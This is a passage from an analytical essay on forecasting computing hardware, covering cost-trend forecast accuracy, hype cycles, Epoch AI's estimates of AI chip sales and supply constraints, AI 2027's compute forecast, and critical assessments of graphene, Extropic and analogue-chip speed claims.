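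Computing is among the most predictable fields in these studies, even though the post-silicon promises did so badly. A prediction that a drone will recognise a tank, for example, doesn't depend on what the drone's chips are made of. Silicon kept improving, so forecasters could be right about what computers would do even if every proposed successor failed.

### Forecasts from cost trends

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts that extend a trend in costs. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For many starting dates in the past, they averaged the yearly change in cost over the previous five years and projected it forward. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

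They worked with the logarithm of cost, so an error is a ratio, such as being wrong by a factor of two. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate. The τ comes from random shocks that add up over time, and the τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend. With m = 5, the formula gives 1.2 for one year and 30 for ten. The typical error is therefore five times as large at ten years, since √(30/1.2) = 5. The actual errors were larger than this version predicted, because a good or bad year tends to affect the next one, and Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula to match.

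The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than predicted. The errors are large but measurable, which is a great advantage over a date that a company announces without an error range. The price of DRAM fell by an average of about 36 per cent a year over the 37-year record. At that rate, it would fall to about 1/90 of its starting level in ten years. The adjusted formula gives roughly a two in three chance that the actual price will be between 1/14 and 1/560 of that level. A company developing a rival memory therefore can't know very precisely what price it will have to beat.

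The method can also estimate the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another by a given year, but only if both have a cost record, and molecular computers have none. The 53 technologies were already established enough to leave a record, so the results can't be used to predict whether a laboratory device will ever go on sale. Farmer and Lafond also used the full records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had, to decide which technologies were improving.

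But their warning about expert opinion is relevant to the post-silicon dates. Experts may share information, follow one another or have an interest in the outcome. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

### Does disappointment lead to recovery?

Supporters of an overdue technology sometimes argue that disappointment is a normal stage on the way to success. The best-known version of this idea is the hype cycle, which the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. Each chart places dozens of technologies on a curve that rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs to everyday use. Gartner says the full cycle often takes three to five years, though some technologies "fall off along the way".

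Gartner publishes new charts every year, so anyone can follow a technology from one to the next. The investor Michael Mullany did this for 20 years of charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). His firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well".

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended this work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If both estimates are right, only about half of all breakthrough technologies enter the trough, because the four in ten that recover from it make up a fifth of the total. Cloud computing, for example, became widely used without a crash. The article mentions carbon nanotubes among the technologies that once caused excitement and have not come back.

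These numbers are rough, because placing a technology on the curve takes judgement. But Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also compared the model with Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that few studies have systematically tested the model with real-time data. On present evidence, a technology in the trough is more likely to stay there than to recover, so disappointment alone is no reason to expect a recovery.

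### Were the failures hand-picked?

The twelve promises may be a biased sample, because people tend to remember the cases that failed, and historians pay little attention to a memory chip that arrives on schedule. Just five overlooked hits would change the result. The record would then be five hits in 17 independent forecasts, which is no longer clearly inconsistent with honest medians. If each forecast had an even chance of being met, five or fewer hits would occur 7 per cent of the time.

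One way to avoid this problem is to score a list fixed in advance. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) did this for all 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* chose in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. The magazine said its picks would soon have a profound effect on the economy. By about 2015, only four had annual sales above $10 billion. Fourteen had sales below $100 million, among them nanowires, quantum wires and universal memory, which HP had hoped to achieve with memristors. Seven were too vague to score.

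Sales of $10 billion within 10 to 14 years is a demanding standard. That period was also too short to judge silicon photonics, which had sales below $1 billion at the time but has since become important for optical links between chips. Still, the magazine missed eight technologies that passed $10 billion, including smartphones and cloud computing. Funk argues that the editors relied too much on university scientists and looked for new science, while most of the big successes came from cheaper chips and faster internet connections. That explanation fits the results, but Funk has not tested it on a new set of forecasts.

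So lists fixed in advance also contain many failures, but far from all of their forecasts failed. These lists support the view that post-silicon promises usually disappoint, but not that they always will.

Doubters can also choose their examples badly. In January 2000, a column on "nano hype" in MIT Technology Review called the story of molecular computers a lie. Its main technical objection was that nobody had shown how to connect billions of molecular switches with wires a dozen atoms thick. That was true, and nobody has done it in the 26 years since.

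But the column also compared molecular computers with 1960s promises it considered fanciful, including computers that would translate languages and take dictation. Those predictions looked like failures in 2000 but were only late, since phones now do both. Gartner's first chart, in 1995, had made the opposite mistake by placing speech recognition close to maturity when it still needed decades of work. The objection about wiring was better evidence because it identified a specific step that nobody had completed and that readers could check again later.

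## Forecasting the supply of AI computing power

Two well-known forecasts of computing power relied on molecular devices that never arrived, and both are now old enough to check.

### Drexler's supercomputers and Kurzweil's thousand dollars

In 1993 K. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of molecular nanotechnology, wrote in Wired that miniaturisation trends pointed to molecular-sized devices around 2015. With such devices, "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket", according to Elon University's copy of the text.

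The fastest supercomputer of mid-1993 performed about 60 billion calculations a second, so a million of them would perform 60 quadrillion. A good phone in 2015 performed perhaps 200 billion simpler calculations a second, about as many as three or four of the 1993 machines. The forecast for a pocket computer was therefore too high by a factor of about 300,000. But the fastest supercomputer of 2015, China's Tianhe-2, performed 34 quadrillion calculations a second, about 570,000 times as many as the 1993 machine. Something close to Drexler's millionfold increase did happen, in a silicon machine that filled a hall and drew about 18 megawatts.

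Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made a similar argument in the 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. Computing had already moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors, then to chips. Kurzweil expected flat silicon chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, made from nanotubes or other molecules, to continue the trend. The essay predicted that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 quadrillion calculations a second, Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain.

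Nvidia's top gaming card of late 2022 cost $1,600 and could do about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That works out to about 400 trillion per $1,000, a fiftieth of what Kurzweil had forecast (or about a thirtieth after inflation). A $1,000 computer in 2001 could do roughly a billion operations a second, so performance per dollar doubled about every 14 months, or every 16 if the card is measured on 32-bit arithmetic. Kurzweil's forecast required a doubling every 11 months. The trend continued without any molecular circuits, though somewhat more slowly than predicted. Most of the gain came from silicon chips designed to do many simple operations at once.

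Kurzweil was partly right that chips would be built in three dimensions. Flash memory makers stack their cells, and the memory beside every leading AI chip is a stack of ordinary DRAM.

### How analysts count AI chips

Today's forecasts start from the number of AI chips sold, which companies rarely disclose. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates it from company accounts, prices, analysts' reports and news coverage. Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to one Nvidia H100:

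H100-equivalents = chips sold × (peak 8-bit operations per second / the H100's peak)

In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300 chips. Each can do about 2.5 times as many operations as an H100, so together they count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

These figures are rough. Most of the 90 per cent ranges span a factor of about two. The evidence is best for Nvidia and worst for Amazon. The database counts chips delivered, which may not be installed for months, and it doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

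A chip's peak speed can also mislead, because the chip does less work when it has to wait for data. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview of its research, lists a November 2026 finding that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An accurate forecast in H100-equivalents could still understate growth in the useful work chips can do.

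### Growth of 3.3 times or 2.5 times a year

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for the world's AI computing power. The earlier estimate was 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent range of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026 its researchers Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You put the rate at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The choice matters a great deal over three years:

(3.3 / 2.5)³ ≈ 2.3

The earlier estimate fits a trend to the computing power sold in each quarter, although its headline refers to "total available computing capacity". The newer figure also describes quarterly additions, so the two rates measure the same thing over different periods. The earlier estimate's period includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and the H100.

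Adding up Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips shows the slowdown, along with a complication.

| Third quarter | H100-equivalents sold, all makers counted | Growth | Nvidia and Google only | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | | 74,000 | |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3 times | 394,000 | 5.3 times |
| 2024 | 1.36 million | 3.5 times | 1.02 million | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9 times | 3.17 million | 3.1 times |

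The database has no figures for Google before late 2022 or for AMD, Amazon and Huawei before 2024. The last three supplied a quarter of the total in the third quarter of 2024, so adding them made sales appear to grow faster than they did. Epoch AI expects the effect on its growth rate to be minimal, but the rate would fall from 3.3 to about 3 if the three had held the same share in earlier years. Their earlier share was probably smaller, which would make the correction smaller too.

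2.5 is the better starting point for a forecast made now, because the surge of 2023 is unlikely to repeat. Even this rate is uncertain. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. One supplier can also change the total. Google's partner Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPU chips between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

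The forecasts differ by a factor of 2.3 in sales but by slightly less in total stock, because both start with the same chips already sold. Buyers had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 13 million of which were sold that year. If annual sales grow 3.3-fold each year, the total will reach about 670 million at the end of 2028, compared with 340 million if they grow 2.5-fold.

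The higher number is hard to believe because it would require so much electricity. A B300 draws up to 1,400 watts, or about 550 watts per H100-equivalent, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. Even if the average chip in 2028 needs only half as much power per H100-equivalent, data centres with 670 million H100-equivalents would draw about 370 gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, doesn't project the world reaching that level until 2031.

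Several other growth rates are easy to confuse with these. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also reports growth of 2.5 times a year, but in the performance of the leading individual machines, which each year used 1.6 times as many chips, each 1.6 times as fast. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, the same doubling time as global sales growing 3.3 times a year. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew 2.3 times a year from 2019.

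### From a shortage of packaging to a shortage of memory

The three main ingredients of an AI chip are a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the advanced packaging that joins them. The processor comes from a logic wafer, usually made by TSMC. HBM is stacked DRAM that feeds the processor with data. In CoWoS, TSMC's version of advanced packaging, the processor and memory sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The finished chip then needs a data centre with enough electricity.

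The scarcest input limits how many AI chips the industry can make. If there are wafers for 10 million chips, packaging for 8 million and memory for 6 million, the industry can make only 6 million chips, even if it gets more wafers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component goes to the four largest American AI chip designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025, these companies used nearly all of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced chip packaging. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and the four companies' share fell to between 80 and 85 per cent. As the packaging shortage eased, memory became scarcer, and by the second half of 2025 the four were using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

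Part of the reason is that newer chips carry more HBM. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, while the older H200 has 141. American export controls had closed off China, previously a large buyer, but demand from the four designers more than made up for the loss. Their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and about two-thirds of the increase went to HBM.

Logic wafers were much less of a constraint. The four designers used only about 11 per cent of the most advanced ones, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs.

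AI chip designers can buy a high share of a component even when it isn't scarce. This is especially true of HBM, which almost nobody else buys. Stronger evidence of an HBM shortage is that all three makers have effectively sold out, and that customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines.

Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and the supply of advanced wafers to become a more serious limit over the next few years, as chips such as Rubin move to TSMC's 3 nm process. Europe 2031 predicts that the supply of EUV machines will be the main limit by 2031, when growth in AI computing power would slow to 1.25 times a year.

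### AI 2027's compute forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), its hardware supplement, predicted that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

Dean expected packaging and memory capacity to double each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. That gives about 1.65 times as many chips a year. Each chip would also become 1.35 times as efficient for its size, so computing power would grow by 1.65 × 1.35, or about 2.25 times a year. Dean deliberately assumed faster growth than the suppliers did. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 1.6 times a year, and SK hynix projected the same growth in demand for memory.

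| | Forecast in April 2025 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stock in March 2025 | 10 million | 9.6 million sold |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 16 million running |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million | About 53 million sold, 42 million running, if sales grew 2.5-fold |
| Growth in packaging capacity, 2025 | 2 times | About 1.9 times |
| Spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year |
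| Data-centre power per H100-equivalent, 2025 | 750 watts | About 1,100 to 1,300 watts |

The figures for the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes that chips start work one quarter after delivery. If the delay were two quarters, only about 12 million chips would have been running. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of over 15 million chips sold, but its data did not yet cover the whole of the previous quarter. The packaging figure uses the monthly capacities that Epoch AI collected, about 37,500 wafers at the end of 2024 and 70,000 a year later.

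The forecast for the end of 2025 was within 20 per cent of the outcome, so it counts as a hit, but it was made only nine months ahead. A forecaster with no view on packaging or memory could have done equally well by starting from 9.6 million and applying the 2.3-fold annual growth of Nvidia's stock since 2019, which gives 17.9 million. The predictions for 2026 and 2027 are harder tests. The end-of-2026 row is an extrapolation, but it suggests that the forecast is still on course.

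Some of the assumptions behind the forecast were less accurate than its total. Companies are spending faster, and each unit of computing power needs at least 40 per cent more electricity, than Dean expected. If all the chips in the 2027 forecast used as much power as a B300, 100 million H100-equivalents would draw about 110 gigawatts. Dean predicted 62.

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found compute growth "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. Across all the numerical predictions, including those about AI abilities and company valuations, progress was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so the group averaged the results by category to keep compute from dominating. Weighting every prediction equally raises the result to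 75 per cent.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. The two grades aren't directly comparable, because the update dropped the predictions about compute in late 2025 and some about benchmarks.

### Have forecasters underestimated conventional supply?

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that chipmakers could supply 100 million H100-equivalents for training AI models by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. It is too early to judge this forecast. If a fifth of all chips are available for training, the central estimate requires a total of 500 million. Growth of 1.75 times a year from the end of 2026 would produce that total by the end of 2030. The low end requires only 100 million, which the industry may reach in 2027. The range is so wide that the outcome will probably fall within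 it, but the study also correctly identified packaging and memory as the main constraints.

Suppliers' growth plans for 2025 were too low. TSMC's packaging capacity grew 1.9-fold, not the planned 1.6-fold. The HBM market almost doubled, from $18 billion to $35 billion by Micron's estimates, though higher prices may explain some of the increase. Forecasts of AI revenue, which pays for the chips, were also too low. In a survey of forecasters, the median prediction for the leading AI companies' combined revenue in 2025 was about half the actual figure. In August 2026, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters reported higher expectations for AI investment than the previous December.

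Incentives may explain part of the difference from the post-silicon promises. A start-up has good reason to promise boldly, since it may not raise money otherwise. An established chipmaker that builds too much is left with an idle factory, as Micron was with 3D XPoint, so it has good reason to plan cautiously.

Still, this record is short and comes from a boom, and one surge in demand could explain all of it. Established companies can also overestimate their own technology, as Intel did in its 2001 clock-speed forecasts. A forecast that extended Epoch AI's 3.3-fold growth would now be too high. Forecasters who expected more in 2025 have also become more cautious. According to Europe 2031, the AI Futures Project projected that year that AI compute would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030, but it expects slower growth in its forthcoming work.

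Money may soon limit the growth of AI computing power. AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so for computing power to grow 2.5 times a year, spending must grow 2.5/1.3, or about 1.9, times a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1 per cent of the world's annual output, so spending in 2029 would approach 7 per cent. Extrapolating the growth in computing power that far therefore also involves a forecast about the world economy.

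### When a new device could matter

None of these supply forecasts includes a post-silicon processor. We can test whether that omission is reasonable by estimating when atom-thin transistors like those imec, ASML and TSMC made on 300 mm wafers in June 2026 could provide 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

The inventions that kept silicon's density rising took about 6 to 12 years to go from a realistic demonstration to volume production. Counting from 2026, the same interval would put volume production between 2032 and 2038, later than the three partners' target of 2031.

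AI chips usually don't use a new manufacturing process immediately. TSMC began volume production at 3 nm in December 2022, but the first 3 nm AI chips in Epoch AI's data were AMD's, which went on sale about two and a half years later, in the second quarter of 2025. Sales can then rise quickly. In the next quarter, 3 nm chips from AMD and Google provided about 6 per cent of the AI computing power sold.

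A newcomer's sales raise its share of the total stock of chips faster when the stock is growing faster. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips less than a year old make up 60 per cent of it, and a newcomer can reach 10 per cent of the stock with a sixth of one year's sales. If growth slows to 1.25-fold a year, chips less than a year old make up only 20 per cent, and the newcomer needs half of one year's sales, or a smaller share for several years.

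Allowing one or two years for this step gives about 2035 if the partners meet their target, and 2036 to 2042 if they take as long as earlier inventions did. These dates also assume that the material succeeds and that it is first used in a processor's main transistors. The record of similar parts suggests that success is likely but far from certain, and imec's roadmap puts the use in main transistors at about 2040. A molecular or superconducting computer would take longer because it is more than a new part for a silicon chip.

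So a forecast of AI computing power up to 2030 can leave these devices out. Optical links are already in use, but they only help chips work together, so they don't add to a count of H100-equivalents.

### The case for a faster path

Past development times might be a poor guide if AI does much of the engineering. AI systems could search for better materials, design circuits and diagnose device failures from test results. The AI industry also has far more money than earlier developers did. IBM spent $20 million a year on its Josephson computer, while AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year.

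The best available measurements of how much AI speeds up work are for software, so they don't show how much faster anyone can develop a transistor. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast. The evaluation group METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

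Forecasters disagree about how much to allow for AI-driven improvements in hardware. Dean assumed that AI would raise the efficiency of the average chip in 2027 only slightly, from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, mostly through chips specialised for running models. The AI Futures Project's current model leaves out AI-driven hardware research, but two of its three forecasters use their own judgement to shorten their predicted timelines for the later stages of AI progress to allow for it.

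Physical work limits how much AI can speed up development. Epoch AI estimates that a factory makes the processor for an AI chip about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. If each experiment on a new process takes as long, about 19 experiments could be run one after another in six years. AI could reduce the number needed by choosing experiments better, and money could pay for more to run in parallel, but neither would get a wafer through the factory much faster. If AI cut the six years to three, production would begin in 2029. With the same delays afterwards, atom-thin transistors would reach 10 per cent of AI computing power in about 2033. For that to happen much sooner, AI would have to shorten the later steps too.

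Customers have paid to speed up a difficult technology before. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to give ASML about €1.4 billion for research, including work on EUV. The money may well have helped, but volume production still did not begin for another seven years.

Customers are again offering to pay for equipment, this time at SK hynix, and the money would go to DRAM factories. AI tools that improve chip design and manufacturing will also help silicon, probably sooner than they help new devices, because silicon engineers have working factories and decades of data to use them on. Faster engineering could therefore bring a new device to market earlier but with a smaller advantage over silicon.

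## How to judge a claim of an imminent hardware breakthrough

News stories regularly suggest that a post-silicon processor is close to production. If one is, a forecast to 2030 cannot ignore it. Six questions help to check such a story, and each comes from a case where knowing the answer would have improved a forecast.

1. Did the team measure a device, a circuit or a whole system? IBM's Josephson gates switched in 13 picoseconds, but a signal path through the planned computer took 3.7 nanoseconds.
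2. Which silicon product did the team compare it with, and from what year? IBM's graphene transistor of 2010 beat silicon transistors whose gates were nine times as long as those Intel was about to sell.
3. What share of the devices worked, and how much did they vary? Nantero could always find some good parts on a wafer, but a memory maker has to sell nearly all of them.
4. Whose equipment made the devices? The atom-thin transistors from imec, ASML and TSMC do well here, because the team used industrial wafers.
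5. Who else has repeated the result? Failed replications were a warning about Schön's transistors long before anyone noticed the copied noise in the graphs.
6. When will there be a product, and what would count as one? Microsoft's target of a "commercially useful" quantum computer in 2029 has a date but no clear test.

The answers mostly show how much development the technology still needs. A bad answer doesn't refute a claim, since nearly every early result has a few bad ones.

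### Comparing devices on the same circuit

Engineers can compare proposed devices fairly before anyone builds a chip by estimating how each would perform in the same circuits. *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (Nikonov and Young, 2013) estimates the area, switching time and energy of circuits such as an adder for many proposed successors to the CMOS transistor. Without a common circuit, inventors can choose whichever measure makes their device look best.

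A common score is the energy-delay product, the energy an operation uses multiplied by the time it takes. Lower scores are better. Energy alone would be too easy to improve, because a silicon designer can also save energy by lowering the voltage and running the chip more slowly. A device that uses a tenth of the energy but takes 50 times as long has a score five times as high.

*Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (2017) summarises earlier results for a 32-bit arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that adds and compares numbers. Only a few of the proposed devices might beat CMOS. Most were slower and used more energy, and spintronic devices, which represent bits by magnetism, scored orders of magnitude worse.

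These scores are physical estimates for devices that work as designed, so a bad score is stronger evidence than a good one. The test can also underrate devices that don't behave like transistors, and the 2017 paper recommends looking for other circuits that suit such devices better. Slow devices that use little energy might also do well on work that can be divided among many of them, as Heath argued for molecules. Nikonov and Young expected future chips to remain mostly CMOS, with a few other devices for special tasks, and so far they have been right.

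*How to Report and Benchmark Emerging Field-Effect Transistors* (2022) sets out what researchers should publish about single transistors. It comes from a group that included people at imec, Stanford, Peking University and NIST, the US standards institute. It recommends reporting the dimensions of the channel, contacts and insulator along with the current, because they all affect it, and comparing devices at the same voltage and charge density. It also recommends reporting the current both as the gate voltage rises and as it falls, since trapped charge can make the two curves differ. By that standard, the relevant mobility for Georgia Tech's 2024 graphene is the low figure from the working transistor.

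### From a better part to a better system

Suppose that multiplication uses 30 per cent of a chip's energy and a new device makes it a thousand times as efficient. If f is the share of the energy that the device affects and s is the improvement in that share, the whole chip improves by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s) = 1 / (0.7 + 0.0003) ≈ 1.43

If a new device replaces parts that use 30 per cent of a chip's energy, the whole chip can become at most 1.43 times as efficient, even if the device uses no energy, because the other 70 per cent is untouched. To make the whole chip ten times as efficient, a new device has to affect at least 90 per cent of the energy. Computer designers call the equivalent limit on speed Amdahl's law.

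New devices also add overhead, such as converters or cooling. If converters use 10 per cent of the original energy, the gain in the example falls from 1.43 to 1.25. If they use 30 per cent, the gain disappears.

*'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit with a claimed million-fold energy advantage over today's chips. The bit works at −269 °C, where removing each watt of heat takes at least 70 watts of cooling power, so the advantage is at most about 14,000-fold. If a real refrigerator needs five times as much power, the advantage falls to about 2,800-fold. That would still be a very large gain, but the figure is for a single bit and excludes the wiring and control circuits of a complete memory.

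### The graphene headline of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 the website HotHardware published *Graphene Discovery Could Unlock PC Chips 1,000x Faster Than Silicon* (Leong, 2026), a story about a real discovery that doesn't involve a chip.

*Subcycle videography of lightwave-driven Landau-Zener-Majorana transitions in graphene* (Eggers, Inzani and colleagues, 2026) describes the physics. The team put a sheet of graphene in a vacuum and hit it with infrared pulses, whose electric field pushed the electrons back and forth. A second, much shorter pulse knocked some electrons out, and a detector recorded their energy and momentum. The team repeated this with different delays between the pulses to assemble a film of the motion, which showed electrons jumping between two energy bands. These jumps happen when the field drives electrons quickly past a point where the bands nearly touch.

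Eggers and colleagues presented their work as a new way to observe electrons. They did not test a transistor or circuit, or make any comparison with silicon. The press release, idw's *A Quantum Elevator in Slow-Motion-Video* (2026), went only a little further by mentioning a long-held suspicion that such jumps could become more important in high-speed electronics.

The most useful result for a chip designer is that electrons kept moving in step with the light for an average of only 9 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) before they scattered, mainly because of vibrations in the crystal. They travel almost 10 nanometres in that time, so a device based on this motion would have to be about that small. But an ordinary lens can't focus the infrared light, which has a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, to a spot much smaller than 5 micrometres. With transistors 50 nanometres apart,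 one spot would cover about 10,000 of them. Metal antennas can concentrate light more tightly, but a processor would need a vast number of them.

Earlier graphene experiments led to similar speed claims. In 2018 *Rasende Elektronen unter Kontrolle*, a German press release from idw, suggested that future computers could be a million times faster, because light oscillates at petahertz frequencies (a petahertz is a million gigahertz). A 2025 study from Kiel University led to a claim of "up to 10,000 times faster", according to Graphene-Info's *Precision electron steering in graphene using ultrashort laser pulses*. Both numbers compare the frequency of light with that of today's electronics. The figure of 1,000 may do the same, since the infrared light in the new experiment oscillates at 30,000 GHz.

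A faster switch wouldn't make a PC 1,000 times faster, because heat already forces designers to run silicon chips far below the speed of their transistors. Physicists have demonstrated light-driven logic gates in graphene, so the field has reached the first of the six stages. However, there is no predicted product date to check.

### Extropic's probabilistic chip

The American start-up Extropic has built actual chips. Their basic circuit, the pbit, has a voltage that wanders randomly between a level that stands for 1 and a level that stands for 0. In a network, the other pbits connected to it set the odds. The chance of a 1 is roughly

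1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here each s is the state of a neighbour, and the adjustable numbers b and w form the program. After many updates, the network produces random samples from a complicated probability distribution. Some AI models can use such samples, for example to generate images.

In October 2025 Extropic announced that its hardware could be 10,000 times as energy-efficient as graphics chips (GPUs). The company states in *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) that this number came from simulations of the planned hardware on small benchmarks. Extropic also paid an independent researcher to repeat the work, but this only checked the simulations and did not measure a chip. X0, an early test chip, showed that the circuits worked, but Extropic acknowledges in *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) that it was too small to be commercially useful.

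That explainer also claims that one random flip of a pbit uses 10,000 times less energy than adding two numbers in a processor. But a flip and an addition do different jobs. To represent a number as the average of N independent flips, the typical error is up to

1 / (2√N)

so 4-bit precision takes about 64 flips and 8-bit precision about 16,000. At 8 bits, the flips would use more energy than the single addition. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because each flip also responds to many neighbours at once, and a program that only needs random samples doesn't have to average them.

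In summer 2026 the company finished designing a larger chip, Z1, with 269,568 pbits and a power consumption of less than a watt. Outside users are due to get access in 2027, according to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026). In July 2026 the company signed a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. Part of the money would pay for demonstrating Z1's performance on AI benchmarks (Extropic (2026)), so the company has not yet demonstrated it.

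In September the company turned to models similar to the transformers behind today's chatbots. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) estimates a gain of over 100 times compared with an H100, with conventional chips handling the operations that Z1 can't. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 10,000 because the task is different, but customers already pay for this kind of work. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so if GPUs become 30 per cent more efficient each year, a hundredfold lead over it would be a 27-fold lead over a GPU of 2027. The new models also have to be as good as the ones they replace.

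Two sources from outside the company offer some support, though neither tests Extropic's chip. Whitelam (2026), in *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, simulated a related kind of machine that matched a simple neural network on a standard classification task. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to build a much larger probabilistic computer.

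Extropic does best on the question about equipment. Its pbits consist entirely of ordinary transistors, and two factories have made versions of X0. The record of molecules and nanotubes is therefore a poor guide to whether Z1 will work. Optane is a better precedent for what might happen afterwards, because its buyers also had to rewrite their software to get the full benefit.

### Peking University's analogue matrix chip

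In October 2025, researchers at Peking University reported a chip that uses resistive memory to solve sets of equations. The equations have the form Ax = b, where A is a known grid of numbers, b is a known list and x is the list to find. Each memory cell stores one number of A as a conductance. A voltage across a cell produces a current equal to the conductance times the voltage, and the wires add up the currents. Amplifiers adjust the voltages until the summed currents match b, and the final voltages give x (*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, 2026).

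The first answer was imprecise because the cells can't store exact values. The team calculated how far the answer was from satisfying the equations, solved for a correction and repeated the process. If each round removes 99 per cent of the remaining error, three rounds reduce the error to a millionth of its original size.

The team claimed that this approach "could offer" 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of the best digital processors at the same precision. *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025), an article that Peking University republished, adds that the speed depends on future improvements. The headline of Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* dropped both qualifications and stated that the chip "is 1,000 times faster". One of the processors in the comparison, AMD's Vega 20, dates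 from 2018.

The team also said the device had already beaten top GPUs on medium-sized problems, but the experiments in the team's Nature Electronics paper solved equations with grids of only 16 by 16. One such problem takes about 2,700 arithmetic operations, far too few to use a GPU's full capacity, so a fair test of throughput would give the GPU thousands of these problems at once.

More importantly, AI models mostly multiply matrices and rarely solve equations like these. If equation-solving took 5 per cent of a program's time, making it 1,000 times faster would speed up the whole program by only 5 per cent. The chip looks more promising for wireless networks, where a base station must separate signals from many antennas. TMTPost's *Chinese Researchers Achieve High-Precision, Scalable Analog Computing Chip Rivaling Digital Accuracy* (2025) links the large speed gains to such tasks.

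A year later, the main problems are still scale and conversion between analogue and digital signals. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* describes how to split a large grid into blocks and is optimistic about reducing the cost of the converters. Resistive memory may not be necessary, since another group has built an analogue solver from two 64-by-64 arrays of ordinary silicon memory cells. The Peking University result is an advance in precision, but it gives little reason to change a forecast of AI computing power.

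### Writing the judgement as probabilities

A single probability that a technology "will work" leaves out most of what a forecaster knows. A forecast is more informative if it gives each stage a deadline and a probability of success, assuming the earlier stages succeed. The numbers below are rough judgements about Extropic.

| Stage and deadline | Chance if earlier stages succeed | Chance of getting this far | What should raise it quickly |
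|---|---|---|---|
| Outside users have working Z1 chips by the end of 2027 | 75% | 75% | Test results from the first finished chips |
| A complete system does useful AI work as well as a GPU of the same year on a tenth of the energy, by the end of 2029 | 10% | 7.5% | An outside laboratory's measurement of total power |
| Volume production by the end of 2031 | 40% | 3% | Repeat orders from a large customer |
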